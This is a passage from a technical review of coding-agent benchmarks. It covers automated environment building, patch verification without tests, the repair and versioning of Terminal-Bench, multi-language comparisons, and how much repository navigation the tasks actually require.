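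The last step is to look for flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. In the *BeyondSWE* (2026) pipeline, an agent starts from a plain Ubuntu container and installs software until the project's existing tests run. The pipeline then turns the agent's successful commands into a Dockerfile, builds the image and runs the relevant tests five times, both with and without the gold patch. It discards any task whose results vary between runs of the same code.

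Running a test five times reliably catches only tests that fail often. A test that fails 10% of the time still passes five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Repetition also misses faults that stay constant during the check. In *SWE-rebench*, a talk about a monthly benchmark of fresh tasks, Badertdinov (2026) recalled that several images once received default dates in the 1970s, which broke tests that depend on the time. Other tests contact an outside service and fail whenever it is down.

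### Leaving the building to agents

All this work limits how many tasks a team can make, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures progress using 334 issues from 40 repositories in nine languages. For each issue, an agent receives the issue, the repository and the gold patch, and must produce a Dockerfile and a test script. The attempt succeeds if the script works as a fail-to-pass test.

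The main measure is the percentage of tasks that meet this condition. Fu and colleagues also recorded how often the agent submitted an environment at all (the commit rate), as well as tokens, time, memory and image size. The best model, DeepSeek-v3.1, succeeded on 37.7% of tasks in SWE-Builder, a harness that divides the job among four agents and sends them back to repair failures. Across models, the average was 30.6% in SWE-Builder and 8.9% in RepoLaunch, where one agent issues commands in sequence.

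Most failures in SWE-Builder came early. 36% of attempts ended because the image would not build, and 18% ended because the agent wrote no working test script. In another 13%, the script wrongly passed on the unrepaired code. Models with stronger reasoning wrote better scripts but were no better at getting images to build.

In *DOCKSMITH*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also used four agents: one reads the repository, one writes the Dockerfile, one writes the test script, and one runs both and explains any failure to the others. They added a controller that forces a change of approach when the same agents keep failing, and a memory of recipes that worked for other projects. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, specifically to build environments, using records of successful builds.

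To keep easy builds from dominating the training data, they scored the difficulty of each Dockerfile as

0.5 × lines + 5 × `RUN` instructions + 3 × system packages.

A Dockerfile with 20 lines, 6 `RUN` instructions and 10 packages scores 70. The sample contains easy, medium and hard files in the ratio 1:2:2. The table gives success rates on Multi-Docker-Eval before and after training, with DeepSeek-v3.1 for comparison.

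| Language | Qwen3-Coder before training | DockSmith | DeepSeek-v3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 35.0% | 63.3% | 57.5% |
| Ruby | 31.7% | 57.5% | 51.7% |
| JavaScript | 11.7% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Python | 23.9% | 51.3% | 47.9% |
| PHP | 6.7% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| Rust | 25.0% | 30.0% | 20.8% |
| C | 20.0% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Java | 6.7% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| C++ | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.9% |
| All | 19.5% | 39.7% | 37.7% |

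Training doubled the model's success rate, which is strong evidence that environment building can be learned. The model's lead over DeepSeek-v3.1 is only about seven tasks. The figures for individual languages are also rough, because each is based on four or five repositories and one awkward project can change it a lot.

A newer system, described in *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), had a 58.4% success rate with GPT-5.5, compared with 46.4% for the best earlier system using the same model. Its agent tries several routes in parallel, such as different operating systems and language versions, and keeps the first environment that it considers finished. The average attempt took 21 minutes and cost $3.12. In tests with a cheaper model, giving a single agent a similar budget to keep trying one route helped much less than trying several in parallel. Success rates remained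 low for C++, Java and Rust projects with every method, because these projects often depend on particular compilers and system libraries that the repository does not name.

Agents often misjudge whether the environments they build work. With the model MiMo-V2.5-Pro, RepoLaunch submitted an environment for 63.8% of tasks, but only 14.7% of tasks had one that worked. Environments that only partly work are harder to spot. If missing packages stop 400 of a project's 1,000 tests from loading and 590 of the other 600 pass, counting only the loaded tests gives a pass rate of 98% instead of 59%. Pan and colleagues avoided this by fixing the expected number of tests in advance for each of 200 Python repositories. Their system replays its finished build script in a clean container. It built 81.0% of the repositories, while the general coding agent Claude Code built 71.5%.

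### Which projects drop out

A project that no one can build produces no tasks. Builds fail more often in some languages than in others, which changes the mix of tasks in the finished suite. If a team started with equal numbers of candidate tasks in Go and C++ and built them at DockSmith's success rates, the finished suite would have about four Go tasks for every C++ task.

The projects that remain in a benchmark tend to have a standard package manager and one obvious test command. Those that need unusual compilers, outside services or several programs running together are more likely to be left out. *EnvAgent* (2026) notes that even hand-built suites may exclude repositories with complex or changing build requirements, since someone has to maintain each environment. Private and very old codebases often have no usable tests.

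A benchmark that includes only projects that run readily, and supplies them already installed, is probably easier than ordinary work, and not just because it changes the mix of languages. An agent fixing a bug also has to run the project, and for the excluded projects, installing and running the code are among the hardest parts of the work.

### Judging patches without running them

One way to include such projects is to evaluate patches without running tests. In *Dockerless* (June 2026), Zeng, Shi and colleagues trained a model to judge a patch by reading the code. The model receives the issue, a reference patch and the candidate patch, then writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break. Separate agents search the repository for answers using commands that only read files. The model then outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely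 the patch is to be correct.

In one case, a patch fixed a Matplotlib bug with different code from the reference patch and passed the tests. Dockerless scored it 0.996, while an earlier verifier that does not inspect the repository scored it 0.035.

Zeng and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Dockerless reached 81.0% on attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and 72.1% on a set covering several languages. GPT-5.4, the best general model they tried on the first set, reached 75.9%. Dockerless scored 78.3% without asking any questions, so most of its ability does not come from searching the repository.

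Dockerless's scores were accurate enough for training. Zeng and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for patches that Dockerless scored highly. The model resolved 62.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for a model rewarded by real tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 35.2% and 35.7%.

Dockerless is much less suitable for grading a benchmark than for training. On SWE-bench Verified, it ranks about one in five pairs of patches in the wrong order. Such errors can average out over thousands of training attempts, but a benchmark result depends on whether each patch passes. Dockerless also needs a reference patch. It was trained on 3,700 issues whose patches had already been labelled using other people's tests, so it may have learned those tests' mistakes. Zeng and colleagues used ordinary containers and tests for their main results.

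Agents also do worse without a prebuilt environment. When Zeng and colleagues gave four leading models only the code and a bare Linux system, the models' scores fell by an average of 7.1 points across three benchmarks.

### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

An environment that passes every check on release day can later stop working because of drift, which happens when a change in something outside the task, such as a package, a web page or an online service, changes the task itself. The best evidence of how much drift and other faults matter comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line of a container. The tasks range from repairing a git repository to training a small model. Most are not repository tasks in the SWE-bench sense, but they have the same parts.

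People and language models had reviewed these tasks before release and looked for ways to cheat. Within months, more than 50 defect reports from users were open. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the whole set. One agent gathered the task files, logs of earlier runs and users' reports. A second looked for defects and proposed repairs, and a third challenged those findings and ran the oracle check. The maintainers made the final decisions.

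They repaired 28 tasks, or 31% of the benchmark, and released the result as version 2.1. Some tasks had more than one type of fault:

- In 16 tasks (57%), the instruction and the tests disagreed. For example, the tests for `query-optimize` required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, which the instruction never mentioned.
- Twelve tasks (43%) had drifted. The repairs removed the outside dependency where possible and pinned it otherwise.
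- Eight tasks (29%) had environment faults, mostly memory, processor or time limits so tight that even a correct solution could fail.

Agents were better at spotting suspicious tasks than at identifying what was wrong with them. The whole workflow flagged 71% of the tasks that the maintainers repaired, and 57% of its flags were right. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because it had helped to choose the repairs. On a separate sample of 34 tasks from a different collection, people confirmed 12 of its 14 flags but also found defects it had missed.

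Cheaper models rarely agreed on which tasks had drifted, so Buchanan and colleagues relied on the oracle check, which tests whether a task's reference solution still works. In every drifted task they found, the drift had broken the reference solution. The check would miss drift that breaks a different, equally valid solution but leaves the reference solution working.

The repairs did not all make the benchmark easier. These pass rates are averages over all the agents tested:

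| Task | What the repair changed | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | Instruction, environment, tests and limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| `sam-cell-seg` | Instruction and tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| `query-optimize` | Instruction and time limit | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| `overfull-hbox` | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

In the `overfull-hbox` task, a broken build had left the tests with nothing to compare the answer against, so wrong answers passed. The biggest gains in pass rates came from five tasks whose tests had often rejected correct answers, and those five account for about 63% of the total change.

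Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, and some agents moved by as many as three places in the ranking. The order stayed much the same, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.958. Spearman's measure compares two rankings of n agents using d, the number of places each agent moved:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation equals 1 if no agent changes rank. With 19 agents, it would be 0.958 if 12 of them each moved two places. A faulty benchmark can therefore still separate strong agents from weak ones, even though its percentages are badly off and its ranking of closely matched agents is unreliable.

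The errors did not affect everyone equally. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over seven points more than the overall trend predicted, while the two weakest agents lost ground. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the faults had mainly held back agents capable of solving them. Faults like these matter more as models improve. (The same paper shows that time limits also distort comparisons between harnesses.)

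Repairs also involve judgement, and two careful repairs of the same fault can produce tasks of different difficulty. The AI company Z.ai had already released its own corrected edition, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, whose environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Where an instruction and a test did not match, Z.ai changed the instruction to describe what the test checks. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the test expects can give away part of the answer.

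### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Once tasks can change, a score means little without a version number. With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted a numbering rule that tells users what to do with their old results. The rule borrows the three-part version numbers common in software:

| Part of the number that rises | What changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Anything the agent encounters: tasks, instructions, data, tools or resource limits | Rerun the agents |
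| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The verifier, e.g. a test that was too strict | Regrade the saved work |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, an unreliable reference solution or the pinning of a dependency | Reuse the scores |

The update from 3.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every recent model always solved them. It also changed resource limits, so old scores no longer applied and the release was numbered 4.0 instead of 3.1. Under the same rule, the repaired version of 2.0 would have been numbered 3.0, because the repair changed instructions and limits.

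Regrading takes much less computation than rerunning the agents, but it works only if someone saved what each agent produced. A patch file is enough for SWE-bench, but if the task was to configure a server, the evaluator may need the whole final state of the container.

The rule that allows earlier scores to be reused after a dependency is pinned seems too lenient. Pinning a package doesn't change the task if earlier runs used the same version. But if the package changed between two agents' runs before it was pinned, the agents faced different tasks, and comparing their old scores is still unfair.

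### Freezing an environment or keeping it current

The simplest way to prevent drift is to build each image once, then store and reuse it, as Epoch AI's public collection does for SWE-bench. Everyone who downloads an image by its digest, a code computed from its contents, gets the same files, whatever has happened to the packages since. This is far better for comparing two agents than having each evaluator rebuild the images from the recipe.

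Stored images have their own weaknesses. Malka and colleagues point out that they are large, hard to inspect, difficult to modify and usually tied to one type of processor. Epoch AI could supply only 1,819 of the SWE-bench images for ARM processors, and it had not tested those. Storing an image also doesn't freeze any live website that a task contacts, and it preserves every mistake in the tests. The tasks also become dated. An agent on the Django task above has to use Python 3.6, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2021.

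Repairing and updating tasks avoids these problems but makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. The best compromise is to change anything only between versions and to publish a record of each change. Maintainers can run the oracle check regularly on the frozen images to learn when outside changes have broken a task, and on fresh builds to learn whether they could still replace an image. They should also keep old versions available so that newer models can be compared with ones that AI companies have withdrawn, which no one can run on the new tasks.

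## What do other languages and frameworks change?

Python runs source files directly, so the verifier for a Django task can test an agent's edit as soon as it has applied the patch. A C++ or Rust project has to be compiled first, and a web service has to be running before it can be tested. Benchmarks beyond Python need extra tooling to do this, and a weakness in that tooling can lower the scores in only one language, so it is risky to conclude from a low score that an agent is bad at a language.

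### What a Python benchmark has to add

A compiler turns source code into a program the computer can run. After applying a patch, the verifier has to rebuild the project, or it will test the program built before the patch. The setup agent in *SWE-rebench V2* adds an explicit rebuild command for languages such as C and C++.

In compiled languages, a test can also fail because of missing code that it doesn't use. In Go or Java, one missing name can stop a whole group of tests from compiling, whereas in Python, often only the hidden test that calls the missing function fails. The whole group then fails before the gold patch and passes after it, so tests unrelated to the change end up on the fail-to-pass list.

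Build tools vary too. Java projects usually use Maven or Gradle, and JavaScript projects often use npm. *SWE-rebench V2* keeps separate base images for versions 11, 17 and 21 of Java's development kit. Checking its candidate tasks took 583,809 container builds averaging 2.71 minutes each, or about 26,400 hours of computing. Slow builds also delay the agent, which may have to wait for the compiler each time it tests an edit.

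The verifier then has to read the results, and every test runner prints them differently. Here is a passing login test in pytest (Python), Go's built-in runner and GoogleTest (C++):

```
PASSED tests/test_auth.py::test_login
--- PASS: TestLogin (0.02s)
[       OK ] Auth.Login (3 ms)
```

Even for SWE-bench's twelve Python projects, people wrote a separate test-log parser for each repository, averaging 23 lines of code according to *UTBoost* (2025). If a log prints timings with the test names, the parser has to drop them, or the same test will seem to have a new name on every run. C and C++ projects use several different runners. In Scala, the order and names of tests in the printed log can change between runs, so *SWE-rebench V2* reads a structured XML report instead.

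Separating tests from code by file path, another Python habit, can fail in Rust because developers often put unit tests in the same file as the code they check. A script that splits the developers' change by path would leave those tests in the gold patch, and the verifier would never run them on an agent's work.

Visual software needs a browser inside the container. Some of its tests compare a screenshot with a stored image, so a different font or browser version can make a correct patch fail. Programs that depend on a database or other running services are harder still to test. *SWE-rebench V2* covers only projects that fit in a single container, which excludes many of the systems that companies run.

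### Four benchmarks beyond Python

For *Multi-SWE-bench* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 68 expert annotators curated issue-fixing tasks. The first version covered seven languages: Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. The later conference version also includes Python and has 2,132 tasks. Models from early 2025 did well on the Python issues but much worse on the rest. They also solved a smaller share of the tasks that annotators rated harder on a three-level scale, which is a reason to check whether the tasks were equally difficult across languages.

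*SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,110 tasks from 21 repositories, none of them in SWE-bench. There are 1,017 tasks in JavaScript, 729 in TypeScript, 199 in Python and 165 in Java. The researchers ran three harnesses with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported the percentage of tasks solved with its standard error, which measures the uncertainty from testing a limited number of tasks.

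| Harness | Python | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 24.1 ± 3.1 | 15.8 ± 2.9 | 12.6 ± 1.0 | 13.0 ± 1.2 |
| SWE-agent | 24.1 ± 3.1 | 16.4 ± 2.9 | 6.5 ± 0.8 | 10.2 ± 1.1 |
| Agentless | 20.1 ± 3.0 | 10.9 ± 2.4 | 7.2 ± 0.8 | 4.7 ± 0.8 |

The model scored highest on Python every time. With SWE-agent, it looks worse at JavaScript than at TypeScript, but with Agentless it looks better at JavaScript. Both differences are more than twice their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

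The harnesses were built for Python. Agentless used a Python-only parser to find the code to change, so Rashid and colleagues had to replace it. Even with the new parser, Agentless found 17.5% of the files that needed editing in TypeScript tasks, compared with 60.9% in Python tasks. Aider normally checks its patch by running the project's existing tests, but Rashid and colleagues removed this step because it would have needed a test command and a parser for every project. SWE-agent requires Python 3.11 inside the container, which conflicted with older system libraries on 129 tasks. A substitute image worked for 111 of these, and the other 18 were counted as failures although the model had not read any code.

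SWE-bench Multilingual is much smaller, with 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages. Yang and colleagues introduced it alongside SWE-smith in April 2025 and kept it small so that it would run quickly. Three of the researchers removed tasks with unclear issues. SWE-bench's *multilingual leaderboard* lists 42 to 44 tasks each for Go, Java, PHP, Ruby and Rust, 43 for JavaScript and TypeScript together, 30 for C and 12 for C++, so each C++ task accounts for more than eight percentage points of the C++ score.

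Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of these tasks in SWE-agent, compared with 63% of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench's announcement presents the gap as room for improvement in languages other than Python. The gap may have other causes, because the two sets share no projects and different people screened them by different rules.

*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) covers JavaScript libraries for work such as web interfaces, diagrams and maps. Its tasks include images or videos in the issue or the tests. The original release had 619 tasks from 17 libraries, with 517 of them in the test set. SWE-bench's website now lists 480, so scores from 2024 and 2026 may cover different tasks. Only 40% of the code changes touch a single file, compared with 83% in SWE-bench, and 28% involve more than one type of file, such as a script and a style sheet. A low score could come from the language, the images or the wider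 edits.

Few of the newest models have comparable scores on these four benchmarks. In October 2026, Berndt and colleagues examined the developers' reports on three leading models. The report on Claude Opus 5.5 included Multilingual and Multimodal, but those on GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon included none of the four. Scores also come from different harnesses. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) uses mini-SWE-agent for Multilingual, whereas *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) reports results for its own models in two adapted harnesses.

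The best recent comparison by language comes from *SWE-rebench V2*, which tested seven models on 60 tasks in each of five languages, with three attempts per task. Claude Opus 4.5, which led overall, solved 36.1% of the tasks in Python, 28.9% in Rust, 26.7% in JavaScript, 19.4% in Scala and 15.0% in Go. These models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably score higher.

### A running web service as the task

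In all of these benchmarks the environment is ready before the agent starts. *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes setting it up part of the test. Its 224 tasks concern backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. In 132 tasks the agent only has to write missing code, and in the other 92 it must also write a Dockerfile that installs and starts the service.

An agent built on GPT-5 made the tasks from open-source repositories. It wrote new tests for a group of related functions in each service, then removed the code that implemented those functions. The tests had to pass on the original service and fail after the code was removed, and people then reviewed the tasks. These checks resemble ExpertCrowd-SWE's first two and, like them, cannot detect tests that reject a valid alternative solution.

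When the agent finishes, the benchmark builds an image from the agent's files, starts the service in a separate container and sends it real HTTP requests, the messages that browsers and apps send to web servers. In one example, the test submits an order for a book and checks for the status code 201, which means "created". It then requests the order by its number and checks that the item is a book. The test does not depend on how the agent organised the code, so the same method works in any language.

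The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over three attempts, all in the OpenHands harness.

| Language | Tasks | Most common framework | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 43 | ASP.NET Core (43) | 46.5 | 38.8 | 36.4 |
| JavaScript | 38 | Express (36) | 69.3 | 57.0 | 46.5 |
| Java | 34 | Spring Boot (31) | 67.6 | 57.8 | 67.6 |
| PHP | 33 | Laravel (20) | 74.7 | 48.5 | 44.4 |
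| Ruby | 33 | Ruby on Rails (22) | 51.5 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
| Go | 29 | net/http (14) | 75.9 | 64.4 | 56.9 |
| Python | 10 | Flask (5) | 73.3 | 56.7 | 30.0 |
| Rust | 4 | Axum (4) | 33.3 | 0.0 | 41.7 |
| All | 224 | 19 frameworks | 63.2 | 50.1 | 49.4 |

Yang, Guo and colleagues see the Rust results as a sign that most models struggle with less common or more complex languages, but those results come from only four tasks, far too few to support that conclusion. The C# figures come from more tasks, but every one of them uses ASP.NET Core, so the effect of the language cannot be separated from that of the framework.

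For the 92 tasks that required a Dockerfile, the paper reports how often the service started and how often a started service then passed its tests. Combining the two rates shows where the failures came from:

| Model | Service did not start | Started but failed the tests | Passed | Failures that came before the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 15% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 38% | 21% | 41% | 65% |
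| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 6% | 43% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 7% | 33% | 90% |

Setup was clearly the main obstacle on these tasks, although the first column also includes services that could not start because the agent's own code was broken. Across the whole benchmark, the causes of failure were more mixed. Of the 107 GPT-5 failures that Yang, Guo and colleagues classified, 38 came from syntax or compilation errors, 35 from missing files or packages, 30 from wrong behaviour and four from other causes.

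Once a service had started, GPT-5 passed the tests slightly more often than Claude did (83% against 80%). But Claude got nearly twice as many services running, and the extra ones may have been harder, so the pass rates don't show that GPT-5 is the better programmer. The harness mattered even more, with GPT-5 scoring 49.4% overall in OpenHands but 18.2% in mini-SWE-agent.

### Is the agent worse at the language?

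*SWE-Bench++* (2025) reports that models did better on its Python and Java tasks than on its Go and C++ tasks, and gives the usual explanation that their training data contains more Python and Java. This is plausible, but many other differences could produce the same result. In every row of the invented example below, an agent scores 60% on 100 Python tasks and 40% on 100 Rust tasks, but it is actually worse at Rust only in the last row.

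| Cause of the gap (invented figures) | The agent's ability | Python: 60% | Rust: 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Solves 70% of tasks in small libraries and 30% in compilers | 75 library tasks, 25 compiler tasks | 25 library tasks, 75 compiler tasks |
| Task size | Solves 80% of one-file tasks and 30% of larger ones | 60 one-file tasks, 40 larger | 20 one-file tasks, 80 larger |
| Test strictness | Writes a correct patch for 60 tasks | Tests accept all 60 | Tests reject 20 of the 60 |
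| Contamination | Can work out 40 tasks unaided | Recalls the fix for 20 more | Recalls none |
| Skill in the language | Differs between the languages | Solves 60 tasks | Solves 40 similar tasks |

Within a benchmark, tasks in different languages can also differ in how many repositories they come from and how many files their solutions change. In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a set of refactoring tasks, the 23 Go tasks come from 16 repositories, but 25 of the 28 TypeScript tasks come from Angular, a framework for web applications, so the TypeScript score mostly reflects performance on Angular. In SWE-PolyBench, the average solution changes 3.6 files in Java and 2.0 in Python. Aider with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.7% of that benchmark's one-file tasks and 8.0% of those involving three files.

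Task size can't be the whole explanation, though. Java changes in SWE-PolyBench edit an average of 9.8 functions and classes, against 2.1 for TypeScript, yet all three harnesses scored higher on Java. Rashid and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the language plays a part. The higher scores could equally reflect the particular repositories or how strict their tests are, which nobody had checked by hand.

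A model's best and worst languages change from one benchmark to another, which is the strongest evidence against reading these scores as language skill. On *SWE-rebench V2*, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 12.2% of the Go tasks, about half its rate in Python and JavaScript, and 21.7% of the Rust tasks. On ABC-Bench, it did best in Go and solved no Rust tasks. GLM 4.7 shows the same reversal. The two benchmarks used different harnesses and kinds of task, but a model that was simply weak at Go should have done relatively badly in Go on both.

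### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The cleanest comparison would give an agent the same task in two languages and grade both results with the same tests. ProgramBench comes close to allowing this because it lets the agent choose the language. Researchers could keep its specification and tests the same but require Python in one set of runs and Rust in another, although the agent might still remember the original program's code. This experiment would measure how well agents write new programs, not how well they repair existing ones.

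Repairs are harder to compare across languages because no two repositories are the same. Researchers would need to match tasks by type of change, number of files and clarity of the issue, take them from many repositories in each language, and check the tests equally carefully. They would also need similar publication dates, a harness whose tools work in every language, and time limits that allow for slow compilers. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang et al., 2026) does part of this by drawing tasks of four sizes, from single functions to complete repositories, from the same 58 projects. This keeps the projects the same when task size changes, but they still differ between its five languages.

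Existing data often do not allow a correction afterwards. Berndt and colleagues found that only four of the seven benchmarks whose tasks they could examine label each task with its language, and only two record difficulty. Samples are also small, and even the carefully built ExpertCrowd-SWE has only about nine tasks per language. Automatic construction skews the sample towards projects that are easy to build, most of all in languages such as C++, where builds often fail.

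Two models that attempt the same tasks in the same harness face the same repositories and tests, so comparing their scores in each language is more informative than looking at one model's scores alone. On ABC-Bench, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both solved 67.6% of the Java tasks, but on Python they scored 30.0% and 73.3%. If the Python tasks were harder for everyone, that alone would not explain this gap. But there were only ten Python tasks, and one model may have seen more of the repositories or suited the harness better, so the gap is a reason to run more Python tasks before calling GPT-5 weak at Python.

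## Do these tasks really require finding one's way through a repository?

People call a task "repository-level" because the codebase is large, the change spans several files, or the right solution depends on code elsewhere in the project. The Django username task qualifies only because Django's codebase is large. One text search finds the code to change, and the fix doesn't depend on the rest of Django.

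The number of files edited also may not reflect how much code an agent has to read. Renaming a function throughout a project may change forty files without requiring much understanding of any of them, while correcting one line that rounds prices in an online shop may require reading the tax and payment code to learn what rounding each requires.

### How many files the solutions change

The gold patches change two or more files in 14.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in 85.6% of the 731 public tasks in the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, according to calculations by Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) in *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*.

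An agent could therefore fail every multi-file task in Verified and still score 85.8%. Those tasks are also much harder than the rest. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, which solved an average of 66.8% of Verified but only about 35% of the roughly 70 tasks with multi-file solutions.

The number of edited files is still a poor measure of how much an agent has to find or read. It can be too high for several reasons:

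- Some files always change together. In Fattha and colleagues' sample from the web browser qutebrowser, nine of the 11 documentation changes were to one help page, which the project generates from a settings file.
- A file that the developers created counts as a changed file, although the agent has nothing to find.
- The instruction may do some of the searching. Pro's official harness includes the added requirements, according to *Scrouting* (2026), and these can name the files to edit, as in the Open Library task.

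The count can also be too low, because a gold patch leaves out whatever the developers read but didn't change. *CORE-Bench* (2026), a set of code search tests, therefore scores finding the places to edit separately from finding other code, tests and documentation that would help. Developers rarely write down what they consulted, so the benchmark uses an automated process to label this wider context.

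### What agents read in SWE-bench Verified

Li and colleagues logged every file whose contents a model saw while working in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5 read only one file in 53.8% of the Verified tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 read more files, but still no more than three in 55.7% of the tasks it solved.

Reading one file is efficient if one file is enough. To find out how much the agents relied on convenient clues, Li and colleagues changed the repositories without changing what the programs do:

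- They routed imports, the lines that name other code a file uses, through a chain of four extra files, so the visible line no longer named the real source.
- They gave the file that needed fixing a meaningless name and put similar decoys beside it. Django's `forms.py`, for example, became `flux_cinder_hh.py`. A folder with the old name forwarded to the real file, so the program still worked.
- They moved fixed values, such as numbers used in a calculation, into separate data files.

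They confirmed that existing tests still passed and that the gold patch, altered in the same way, still solved each task. The models then attempted the original issues again.

| Model | Solved, original | Solved, altered | Files read, original | Files read, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 17.3 | 24.9 |
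| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 52.0% | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 42.6% | 4.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 53.4% | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Average | 66.8% | 49.8% | 4.8 | 13.2 |

This is good evidence that clear file names, direct imports and nearby values make many Verified tasks easier. It is weaker evidence that agents cannot find their way around real projects, which do not normally contain decoys or chains of meaningless imports.

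A second experiment raises the same doubt. Li and colleagues turned the altered repositories into new tasks, such as restoring a missing link in an import chain, and combined them with the multi-file issues. The models averaged 25.3% on the combined set, but this is hard to compare with the 66.8% because most of the tasks are different. GPT-5 repaired only 11.1% of the import chains, but it repaired 81.9% when the prompt explained in general terms how the repositories had been disguised, without giving any answers. Li and colleagues conclude that agents read the right files but fail to work out how they fit together. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the agents did not expect the code to be disguised.

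*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports a smaller effect from a different set of behaviour-preserving changes. Pass@1 on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the extra actions were for exploring and locating code. Models may have scored higher on the original repositories partly because they recalled file paths from training, which no longer helps once the files have moved.

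### What an agent needs to read

Measuring navigation directly requires a list of the code that matters for each task. *ContextBench* (2026) provides these lists for 1,136 tasks from Verified, Pro and two multilingual benchmarks. Experienced developers started from the code that the gold patch changes and marked the related functions, classes and data. GPT-5 then tried several times, typically five, to write a patch that passed the tests, given only the marked code. If a patch passed, a second developer removed any marked code that seemed unnecessary. If none did, two more developers in turn marked the code from scratch, in case the first had missed something.

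The marked code spans an average of four files, 20 functions or classes and 460 lines per task. These figures are probably higher than those for typical benchmark tasks, because the selection favoured tasks that few agents had solved and whose edits were large or scattered.

Two percentages describe how well an agent searches. Recall is the share of the necessary code that it found, and precision is the share of what it found that was necessary. If a task needs four files and the agent opens five, three of them correct, its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

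F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here it is 0.67. The table gives recall, then precision, for four models in mini-SWE-agent, on a subset of 500 tasks. "Blocks" are definitions such as functions and classes.

| Model | Files | Blocks | Lines | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% / 67% | 63% / 45% | 59% / 37% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68% / 71% | 65% / 37% | 61% / 30% | 47.2% |
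| Devstral 2 | 66% / 69% | 48% / 58% | 40% / 49% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% / 75% | 39% / 63% | 31% / 53% | 36.4% |

All four models missed more than a quarter of the necessary files. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the most selectively, but missed over two-thirds of the necessary lines and solved the fewest tasks. The two models with the highest line recall solved the most. This doesn't show that finding more code caused the better results, because there were only four models and stronger models may be better at both searching and repairing. GPT-5 did not consistently search better with more elaborate harnesses than with this minimal one.

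Agents also lost track of relevant code after finding it. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it considered essential, and the list left out some necessary code that the agent had already seen. The loss was more than twice as large for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 as for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The answer key depends partly on the developers' own solution. For 82 tasks with two different passing patches, *ContextBench* marked the necessary code separately for each patch and found an average overlap of 0.95 out of 1 between the two sets. But each pair of patches was equivalent in meaning, so this check provides little evidence about solutions with a different design.

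### Finding files without writing a patch

Other benchmarks test only whether the agent can find the relevant files, without asking for a repair. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) has 427 samples of everyday development work from 25 repositories. The agent may need to find the tests related to a change, the other files needed to act on a reviewer's comment, the source file responsible for a failing test, or the files affected by an edit. In 82 samples, the right answer is that the repository contains nothing relevant.

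Qin and Xie examined logs for 287 samples of the first three kinds. GPT-5.4-mini never touched a relevant file in 35.2% of them. OpenAI's Codex harness missed every relevant file in 27.2% of samples with GPT-5.4 and in 29.3% with GPT-5.5.

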